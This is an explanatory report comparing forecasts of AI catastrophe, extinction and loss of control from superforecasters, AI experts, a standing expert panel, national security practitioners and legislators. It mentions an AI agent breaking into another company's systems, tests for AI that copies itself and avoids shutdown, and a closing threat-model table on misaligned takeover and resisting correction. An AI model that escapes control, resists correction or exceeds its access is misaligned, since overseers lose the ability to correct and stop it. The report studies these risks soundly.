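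Neither question covers a loss of control without mass killing, and some of the arguments for low forecasts apply only to death tolls. For instance, several teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. This is a good reason to think extinction unlikely, but an AI system could still control the survivors.

The experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid strikes, where the historical record gives a rough rate. Both groups put it at about 0.004% by 2100. For extinction from nuclear war, the specialists gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. Both groups expected AI to improve quickly, but they disagreed about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters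 gave 2% to 3%.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. With the deadline extended to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. Doubts about the arrival of AGI therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low estimates, but a sixfold gap remained for 2100 when both groups assumed it would arrive. The follow-up question did not specify the cause of extinction, so a little of the increase may be unrelated to AI.

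Superforecasters still treated AI as a priority despite their low estimates of the risk. Both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, or assign 100 new researchers. The one exception was that, after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

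### Reciprocal scoring

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback comes too slowly and the stakes are extreme. A $10 bonus payable in 2100 does not motivate forecasters, and a bonus for correctly predicting extinction could never be collected.

Their remedy was reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting the judgments of other skilled forecasters. On each question with a date after 2030, participants gave their own estimate and then guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer a guess was to a group's answer, the higher it scored. For extinction by 2100, a guess of 0.5% for the superforecasters would have scored higher than a guess of 5%, since their median was 0.38%.

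The method relies on the idea that if the other group is good at finding the truth and cannot coordinate its answers with yours, your best guess at its answer is your own best estimate of the truth. Karger's team tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with known answers. One group of 500 received no payment for accuracy, another was paid for being close to the truth, and the last was paid for being close to what superforecasters said. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

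That experiment used the kind of question that superforecasters are already known to answer well, so predicting their answers was a good way to predict the truth. Nobody knows whether they are good at forecasting extinction by 2100, and if they share a blind spot, reciprocal scoring rewards people for reproducing it. Karger also points out that the choice of group matters, because people paid to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject may do best by saying 50%, whatever they believe themselves.

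The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the rest. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters. Among the five best-scoring AI experts it was 3%, far below the 12% for AI experts as a whole. For extinction, the medians for the two top-scoring groups were 0.088% and 0.24%. If people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well, these lower estimates deserve more weight.

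These results may not reflect greater insight. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with a low estimate will guess low for the superforecasters and score well for that reason alone. Only five experts were in the top fifth, so very few such people would be enough to produce the result.

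The headline medians in the table are the participants' own beliefs, but on long-run questions participants were paid for their guesses about other people's beliefs. This is a weaker incentive than "paid for accuracy" suggests.

### Why argument moved so few people

In the first stage, before any discussion, the median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 0.5% among superforecasters and about 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger puts little weight on even this movement, because the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety rather than to anything the superforecasters told them.

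Participants blamed low effort for some of this. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Damien Laird, a participant who saw comments and messages dwindle over the months. Other participants recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought many were excellent, but compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

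Complaints about expertise came from both sides. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed no experts with deep knowledge of machine learning, although the organisers say that their experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. After years among people who took AI seriously, McCluskey had nearly forgotten that clever people could think it was mostly hype, and admitted having no explanation ready for them. Some exchanges made no progress because the two sides accepted different kinds of evidence. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion.

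Those earlier estimates may also have acted as anchors, pulling participants' own forecasts towards them. The background material on AI listed seven of them, and four were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the extreme position and were reluctant to go beyond it. If so, the anchors lowered the forecasts of the most worried participants, though they may equally have raised those of the least worried.

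The organisers found a much stronger anchoring effect among the public in the survey behind the experiment on college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite. The median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 started at 2%, close to the AI experts' figure, and fell to one in 30 million once people had seen the example odds. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the lowest of the example odds, and several respondents chose the lowest that was left. These people may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. When Karger described this work in 2024, the team had not tried it on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how many of the figures in the table would stay about the same if those forecasters also saw example odds. Superforecasters work with small probabilities more often than most people do, so their estimates should shift less.

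Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why forecasters might still disagree after sharing evidence for four months. People who weigh evidence impartially should converge, but people who look for evidence to confirm their views may not. Looking for confirmation is easier when forecasts won't be tested for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Their long-run forecasts could still be sincere and well reasoned, since someone who expects AI to be harmless until it becomes very powerful would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

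### A search for questions that would change minds

Karger concluded that the tournament had spread people over too many subjects with too little structure. In April and May 2023 the Institute followed it with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It involved only 22 people and covered a single subject. It produced the estimates of 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 given at the start of this comparison of fields. Those figures do not represent the views of experts and superforecasters in general, because the organisers recruited from the two ends of the range of opinion.

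All 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended most of them, and several had strong forecasting records. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls where each person had to summarize the other's position.

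By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This counts against the idea that the groups disagree because they don't understand each other's arguments. The sceptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

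The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on a few dozen of them. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event in question was and the risk of an existential catastrophe if it happened.

A forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. This limits how much they can expect to change their mind. If someone at 25% gives an event a 20% chance and would drop to 6.2% if it happened, they must rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues use this example to illustrate the best question for a typical worried participant, which was about 5% as informative as learning the outcome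 for certain. A sceptic at 0.1% has much less room to move. To be consistent, they can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If a group did find this, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the worried group's would stay at about 25%. If not, the worried group's would fall to about 23%. Either way, the gap would stay above 20 percentage points. For the typical pair, the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

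The other informative questions differed between the groups. Sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters as a group changed their minds, while one of the worried group's top questions was whether respected researchers in AI alignment changed theirs. Both groups may simply be deferring to their own peers, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes, including whether AI would raise American economic growth above 4% a year before 2030.

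There may be better questions that nobody thought of, or events before 2030 may reveal little about the seventy years that follow. The participants' near-agreement over a thousand years (30% against 40% for the broader set of harms) points towards the second explanation, as do their answers about power. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

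Changing only the outcome also narrows the gap, but by less. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the sceptics gave 1% and the worried group 32%, a ratio of 32 to 1, compared with more than 160 to 1 for existential catastrophe. The rest of the convergence must come from the longer period and the inclusion of milder harms, and perhaps also from ignorance. Nobody has any skill at forecasting the year 3000, and people who have little idea of an answer often give one near the middle of the scale.

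### Base rates and the missing reference class

Superforecasters' numbers are low largely because they take the outside view and start from base rates. Predictions of advanced AI have often been wrong, as several teams in the 2022 tournament pointed out, and humanity has survived every earlier technology. Extinction by 2100 would also require a long series of things to go wrong in a short time. Someone would have to build an extremely capable system, it would have to pursue a goal incompatible with human survival, the safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to lose the resulting fight. Starting from base rates is a large part of what made superforecasters accurate on other questions, so it would be odd for them to stop doing it here.

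The worried participants replied that no past event is similar enough to supply a rate. The estimate depends heavily on which past events a forecaster uses, as some invented but plausible numbers show. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and a forecaster who takes those years as the reference class would put the chance of extinction in the next 75 at about 75 in 300,000, or 0.025%. Another might count major technologies. If there have been 50 and none has wiped out humanity, a standard rule for events that have not yet occurred (one divided by the number of cases plus two) gives 1 in 52, or about 2%. A third might use the worried group's comparison with large mammals, which gives 50% if half of those species died out after humans arrived. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, and forecasters cannot tell from the historical data which class AI belongs to.

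Uncertainty about which reference class applies pushes forecasts up, because the largest rate dominates the average. A forecaster who gives the mammal comparison a 5% chance of being the right one, and ignores every other source of risk, arrives at 2.5%. A forecast of 0.12% requires giving that comparison less than a 0.25% chance. One worried participant in the 2023 exercise similarly argued that competing reference classes should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points. The worried side also answered the argument about long chains of events by saying that human survival requires many things to go right too.

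Sceptics have a serious objection to comparing AI with the humans who drove mammoths to extinction. People design AI and have a chance to test, regulate or switch it off, while mammoths had no such influence over humans. If those differences matter as much as sceptics believe, the comparison deserves almost no weight, and a forecast well below 1% is reasonable. The disagreement then depends on whether people will keep enough control over AI development for those differences to matter, which no base rate can answer.

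### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 figures come from a small group of experts at a time when few people had used a chatbot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's replacement for them, a panel usually known as LEAP. It collects forecasts every month from 339 experts, whom the organisers deliberately picked from industry, academia and policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the questions will have answers within a few years. For example, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity and assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030.

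The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between superforecasters and experts in the early survey waves. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress. METR (2025) found the same tendency in a survey that asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing power (the amount of computation available for AI, adjusted for better methods) would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, compared with 8% for the superforecasters.

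In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered a question about catastrophe that used the same threshold as in 2022. Experts made separate forecasts for slow AI progress to 2030, with AI a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
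|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is lower than the 2022 experts' in both scenarios, even though AI advanced greatly between the two surveys. The most likely reason is that LEAP draws on a wider range of people than the 2022 tournament, which attracted volunteers interested in existential risk. A real fall in worry would also lower the figure, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from these figures alone.

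They also cannot be combined into a single forecast without a probability for rapid progress. The 23% that an early LEAP report appeared to give for this came from asking panellists what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. That is a prediction about colleagues' opinions, much like those in reciprocal scoring. A panellist could expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario even if it had not really come about. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

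For the Institute's smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, the old pattern has disappeared. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance of happening by 2050, slightly above the experts' 62% and double the public's 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, so these forecasts are mostly about accidents and misuse and give little information about the risk of AI systems escaping control. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

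It is harder to tell whether the 2022 gap persists on catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for that question. If superforecasters still hold their 2022 figure of 2.13% for 2100, the LEAP experts would match them in the slow scenario and give nearly five times their probability in the rapid one, compared with almost six times in 2022. The gap would be smaller if superforecasters have become more worried, and could be as wide as in 2022 if they have become less worried. The closest indirect evidence is METR's question about acceleration, where experts gave two and a half times the superforecasters' probability. Because rapid progress raises the experts' estimates of catastrophe, a gap of roughly that size would not be surprising, although the forecasts of smaller disasters, where superforecasters were the more worried group,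 gave no reason to expect it.

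## Security and government experience: what practitioners and policymakers expect

If people lost control of an AI system, military officers, diplomats and intelligence officials would handle much of the response, but forecasting researchers had hardly surveyed them before 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute calling them "very difficult to reach". In the first survey to reach more than a few of them, the median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

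### Who answered the survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in all domains) unless scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

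Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for answering over 70 questions, and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents had served or were still serving in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Department of Defense, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President.

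They were not typical officials, however. About 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Among those with government experience, 55% listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise and only 35% listed defence. The sample therefore represents people who handle AI policy within the national security community, and little can be inferred from it about the much larger number of officers and analysts who don't. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who already considered AI an important issue. All respondents were based in the United States.

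About 32% of the people invited took part, roughly twice the rate in the survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. The higher rate offers limited reassurance about bias, because Grace's team invited nearly everyone who had published at certain venues, while the think tank invited people it knew or had heard of. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction. But a larger sample recruited in the same way would have less random error and the same bias.

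The funding raises a similar concern about who took part. The answers were confidential and two of the survey's four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, so there is little reason to suspect the funder altered the results. But the project's public page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, lists a "catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among its subjects and compares the project to the physicist Arthur Compton's wartime estimate of the odds of a catastrophic accident in an atomic bomb test. Anyone who looked the project up before replying would have known it was about disaster. Grace's team avoided this problem by leaving risk out of their invitation.

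### The 33% answer

Respondents disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. The middle half of their estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The estimates clustered towards both ends of the scale, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median of 33%.

Some of this disagreement may come from how respondents understood the question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as AI operating "outside human control", but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". A temporary lapse would count under the first description but not the second. If some respondents were thinking of temporary lapses and others of a permanent loss, their answers would cluster at the high and low ends, as they did.

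Real disagreement would produce the same pattern, and the written comments include some. Some respondents thought a true loss of control fairly unlikely, or argued that people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. Others ranked it among the most serious and underrated risks. Several described a gradual process in which people hand over work, lose the skills to do it, and stop noticing what the AI systems do. Someone who counts this as loss of control could reasonably give a high probability without expecting any AI system to rebel.

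The organisers have described the result inaccurately. In their press release, they wrote that 33% of respondents expected the scenario to occur, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. The share who thought the scenario more likely than not must lie between about a quarter and a half, since at least a quarter gave 75% or more and no more than half gave above 33%. At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey, said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the median respondent gave this a probability of 33%.

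The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili was sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the answers. They would probably have mattered more to people who counted any escape from human direction as a loss of control than to people who were thinking of a permanent loss.

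### Catastrophe and acceptable risk

The questions about deaths had clearer outcomes, and respondents chose from ranges of probabilities. For an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% chose 10% or higher, and 40% chose 5% or higher. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next 50 years below 1%.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. A further 24% felt too uncertain to name a limit, and the rest chose one between 1% and 5%.

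Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they find acceptable. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk of catastrophe in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) in the same range, and 22 (39%) in a lower one. The survey's most publicized finding, that 61% judge the risk to be at or above their limit, combines the first two groups.

Those 34 people are 31% of the whole sample, so Shanahan and Reiner overstate the result when they attribute this view to "a majority of respondents". The nine people who chose the same range twice could have risk estimates above or below the risk they would accept. For example, someone who estimates the risk at 1.5% and would accept 4% could choose "1% to under 5%" both times. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 61% would be about ±13 percentage points.

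If all 111 respondents answered the question about limits, about 84 named a level of risk they would consider too high, and roughly 28 of those declined to estimate how high the risk is.

On a separate question, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety over speed in AI development, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% preferred a balance. About 36 people leaned towards safety, close to the 34 who judged the risk to be at or above their limit, but the published figures don't show whether the two groups are the same people.

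### Which answers can be compared

The 33% from national security professionals is nearly seven times the 5% median that machine-learning researchers gave in 2023, but the figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different outcomes. The researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. The security professionals estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control, which people might survive and perhaps reverse. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how likely each group thinks it is that lost control would lead to extinction, and neither group was asked.

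In the security survey, the median forecast for loss of control within ten years was 33%, while most respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gave both answers must think that fewer than about one loss of control in 33 would kill everyone. The two answers may not come from the same people, but they suggest that many respondents were thinking of something far milder than human extinction.

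The answers about deaths are easier to compare.

| Question | National security respondents, 2026 | Closest figures from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% | No equivalent question |
| AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% chose 5% or more; 26% chose 10% or more | LEAP experts, 2026, for the death of over 10% of humanity: median 1% with slow AI progress, 5% with rapid progress |
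| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Majority chose below 1% | Machine-learning researchers, 2023, for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years: median 5%. Tournament AI experts, 2022, for extinction by 2100: median 3%. Superforecasters: 0.38% |

The security group looks less worried than the researchers about extinction, the opposite of what the 33% suggests. If the researchers' 5% were spread evenly over the century, about 2.5% would fall in the first 50 years, while most security respondents gave less than 1%. The researchers' question also included permanent disempowerment, which could account for the rest of the gap. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament answered about extinction alone, and their medians of 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100 imply about 2% for the next 50 years. Most security respondents would be below that too, and their answers are compatible with the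 superforecasters' 0.38%.

For catastrophe, the best comparison is with LEAP, the expert panel whose ninth survey wave the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, while the security survey was open. LEAP's threshold was AI killing a tenth of humanity, about 80 times the security survey's threshold of 10 million people. Anyone who gives the higher toll a 5% chance must give the lower one at least 5%. If the security respondents shared the LEAP experts' view of a world with rapid AI progress, at least half of them should therefore have chosen 5% or more. Only 40% did, even though most of them expected AGI by the early 2030s.

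However, the 40% probably includes people who declined to give an estimate in the total. If about 28 of the 111 declined, the 44 people who chose 5% or more make up just over half of those who gave a figure. The security group then looks about as worried as the LEAP experts were when they imagined rapid progress, and perhaps less so, since its 5% threshold is much easier to reach. Neither calculation supports the idea that a career in national security makes people especially fearful of AI catastrophe.

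Government experience is more relevant to whether officials would notice a problem and act on it. Respondents were divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI: 39% were confident, only 5% were very confident, and another 39% were sceptical. They were pessimistic about the response, and generally agreed in their written answers that the government had no framework for turning a warning sign into a decision. These written answers deserve more weight than the respondents' numerical answers about AI behaviour, because they concern institutions the respondents have worked in.

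### Security engineers

A headline about "security experts" could refer to national security professionals, who deal with threats to a country such as hostile states, terrorism and nuclear weapons, or to cybersecurity professionals, who protect computers, networks and data. Cybersecurity work includes limiting what a program can reach, finding out how an intruder got round those limits, and removing the intruder. Most of the people who answered the think tank's survey are national security professionals, but cybersecurity professionals have more relevant experience on whether operators could contain an AI system that was trying to get out.

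Only about 15 of the respondents with government experience (16%) named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. An optional part of the survey on cybersecurity drew 42 respondents, whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe as mostly cybersecurity experts. If so, at least six or seven of the roughly 14 respondents without government service must also have been specialists, unless the description is based on a looser standard of expertise.

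One question in this part came close to loss of control. It asked how confident respondents were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, answered that it "depends entirely on implementation". That is sensible, since a system running on one company's servers is much easier to stop than one that has copied itself elsewhere. But the question assumed that the system had already exceeded its scope, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought that was.

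No published survey appears to have asked security engineers how likely a loss of control is. The only evidence of their opinion is individual statements and surveys about the AI tools they use now. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of more than 3,400 people in auditing, cybersecurity and related work did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that the training company SANS Institute found 63% of practitioners had seen significant shortcomings in AI used to detect and respond to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. In ISC2's *AI pulse survey 2026* (2026), 80% of cybersecurity professionals thought it very important to establish when to override an AI system's decisions.

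These results show that many organisations have not worked out how to supervise the AI they already use. They are also relevant to whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, one of the points on which safety researchers and other AI experts disagree most. Someone who has never timed a shutdown has little basis for assuming it would be quick. But they may still be able to carry one out, and the systems in these surveys were not resisting. A security engineer could find an employer's AI controls poor and still consider a permanent loss of control very unlikely.

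The few respondents who wrote about the subject blamed ordinary weaknesses in computer security more than new AI capabilities. One respondent to the cybersecurity questions expected AI systems to be very good at finding and exploiting gaps that most organisations already have, but not to "break security". Others in the wider survey warned that poor security practice could make a loss of control possible. If they are right, a forecast should depend partly on how well companies and governments maintain their systems, which security engineers can judge better than most AI researchers.

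### Legislators, their staff and officials

There is even less evidence about policymakers. No published survey appears to have asked legislators, their staff or a broad group of officials in any country for the probability of a loss of control. The think tank's sample comes closest, because 17% of its respondents with government experience (about 16 people) had worked in Congress or one of its support agencies, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report their risk estimates separately. The panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers included policy advisors and governance specialists, but the organisers reported its answers only in aggregate, according to MIT Sloan.

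Surveys on Capitol Hill have covered AI legislation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional staff favoured a combination of federal and state rules for AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 11% thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI. The second result is a forecast and could inform an estimate of the danger, but a respondent might expect no legislation and still see little risk.

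Experts who advise governments also offer policymakers no single estimate of how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says expert opinion on this varies greatly, and treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Official mandates also differ by country. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers loss of control, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Officials in the two countries may still be equally worried about loss of control, since a mandate shows only what a government has chosen to work on.

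Outsiders must therefore infer lawmakers' beliefs from their speeches and bills, which are poor evidence of private probabilities. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prevent the development of superintelligence. He told the House that no company, government or individual "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Like Christiano's warning, this is a conditional claim, so someone who accepts it could put the chance of losing control in the next ten years at 1% or 90%, depending on how fast they expect AI to improve.

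Support for a bill also depends on how much risk a legislator will tolerate. Suppose one legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and would accept no more than 0.5%, while another puts it at 15% and would accept 20% to stay ahead of China. The first should vote for a ban and the second against it, even though the second thinks a catastrophe is far more likely. The national security respondents' limits varied this widely, from below 1% to 20% or more.

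Political incentives also make it harder to infer how worried politicians are from the positions they take. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation in 2026 to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters in a poll agreed with the proposal, so a politician could support it without being especially worried. Meanwhile, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million before the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians they considered insufficiently supportive of AI development, which gives worried politicians a reason to keep quiet. Supporting Sobel's bill was less politically risky because it was a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it.

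ControlAI's campaign in Britain also illustrates how much politicians' public positions depend on what other politicians do. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a staff member's account, describes asking parliamentarians to endorse a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. At first, parliamentary staff and MPs warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Some had presumably learned about the risk from the briefings. But signing also became safer as others signed, which ControlAI was counting on, so the signatures are not 100 independent judgments.

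The statement's wording makes it even harder to infer how likely a signatory thinks extinction is. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. A signatory can accept this as fact whatever they think of the risk, and someone who put the risk at one in a thousand might well agree that it deserved priority.

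Legislators' public statements are also an imperfect guide to what they believe. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and a second to score how seriously each member took AGI and existential risk. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members, over a quarter of Congress. About 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those either did not discuss existential risk or worried mainly about losing a race with China. A reader who had worked in politics commented that what members say in public is distinct from what they believe, and suggested comparing their statements with their votes. But votes, like bills, depend on risk tolerance and political pressure as well as on probabilities.

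According to the same analysis, three of the members most concerned about AI safety had a technical background, including Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s. Technical knowledge may raise concern, but selection could also explain the pattern, as it could among AI researchers. Don Beyer, another of the three, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning while serving in Congress, which someone already concerned about AI might do.

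Anonymity seems to make some difference to what people will say. In the think tank's cybersecurity questions, 93% of respondents favoured some regulatory standard for AI, but the Institute for Security and Technology remarked that this consensus had not led to broad public calls for regulation. Leaving office may have a similar effect. A former British defence secretary who was retiring from Parliament argued for a ban on superintelligence in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, after believing throughout their career that nuclear war was the greatest threat to humanity. The article gives no probability for either danger.

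## Threat models: what each group thinks will go wrong

When national security professionals estimated the chance of losing control of AI, some seem to have pictured a system breaking out, and others a slow handover of decisions that nobody could later reverse. These are different threat models. A threat model describes the source of the harm, the steps that lead to it, the defences that fail, and the harm itself. Forecasters who agree on a probability may hold different threat models and therefore want different precautions.

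| Threat model | Source | Steps | Defences that fail | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hostile state or terrorist group | Uses an obedient AI system to design a pathogen, then makes and releases it | Limits on what the AI will help with, checks on DNA orders | Mass death |
| Misaligned takeover | The AI system | Pursues goals its makers did not intend, gains resources, resists correction | Testing, monitoring, the off switch | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps extinction |
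| Gradual handover | No single culprit | Organisations pass work to AI and their staff lose the skills to take it back | Human oversight that exists mostly on paper | Disempowerment without a struggle |
| Accident | A faulty AI system | An error spreads through a power grid or a warning system | Human checks, backup systems | Anything from dozens of deaths to nuclear war |
| Takeover by people | A government, company or faction | Uses obedient AI to replace the soldiers and officials it would otherwise need | Courts, elections, refusal of orders | Permanent authoritarian rule |

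Only misaligned takeover and gradual handover clearly involve people losing control of AI. In misuse and in takeover by people, the AI system does what its operator wants.

### The security formula

Security analysts commonly calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of attacking a chemical plant this year, an attack would have a 30% chance of succeeding, and a successful one would kill 1,000 people. The risk is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 30 expected deaths. Analysts judge threat from capability and intent together, because a state with missiles poses little threat if it has no quarrel, as does a group with a grievance but no weapons.

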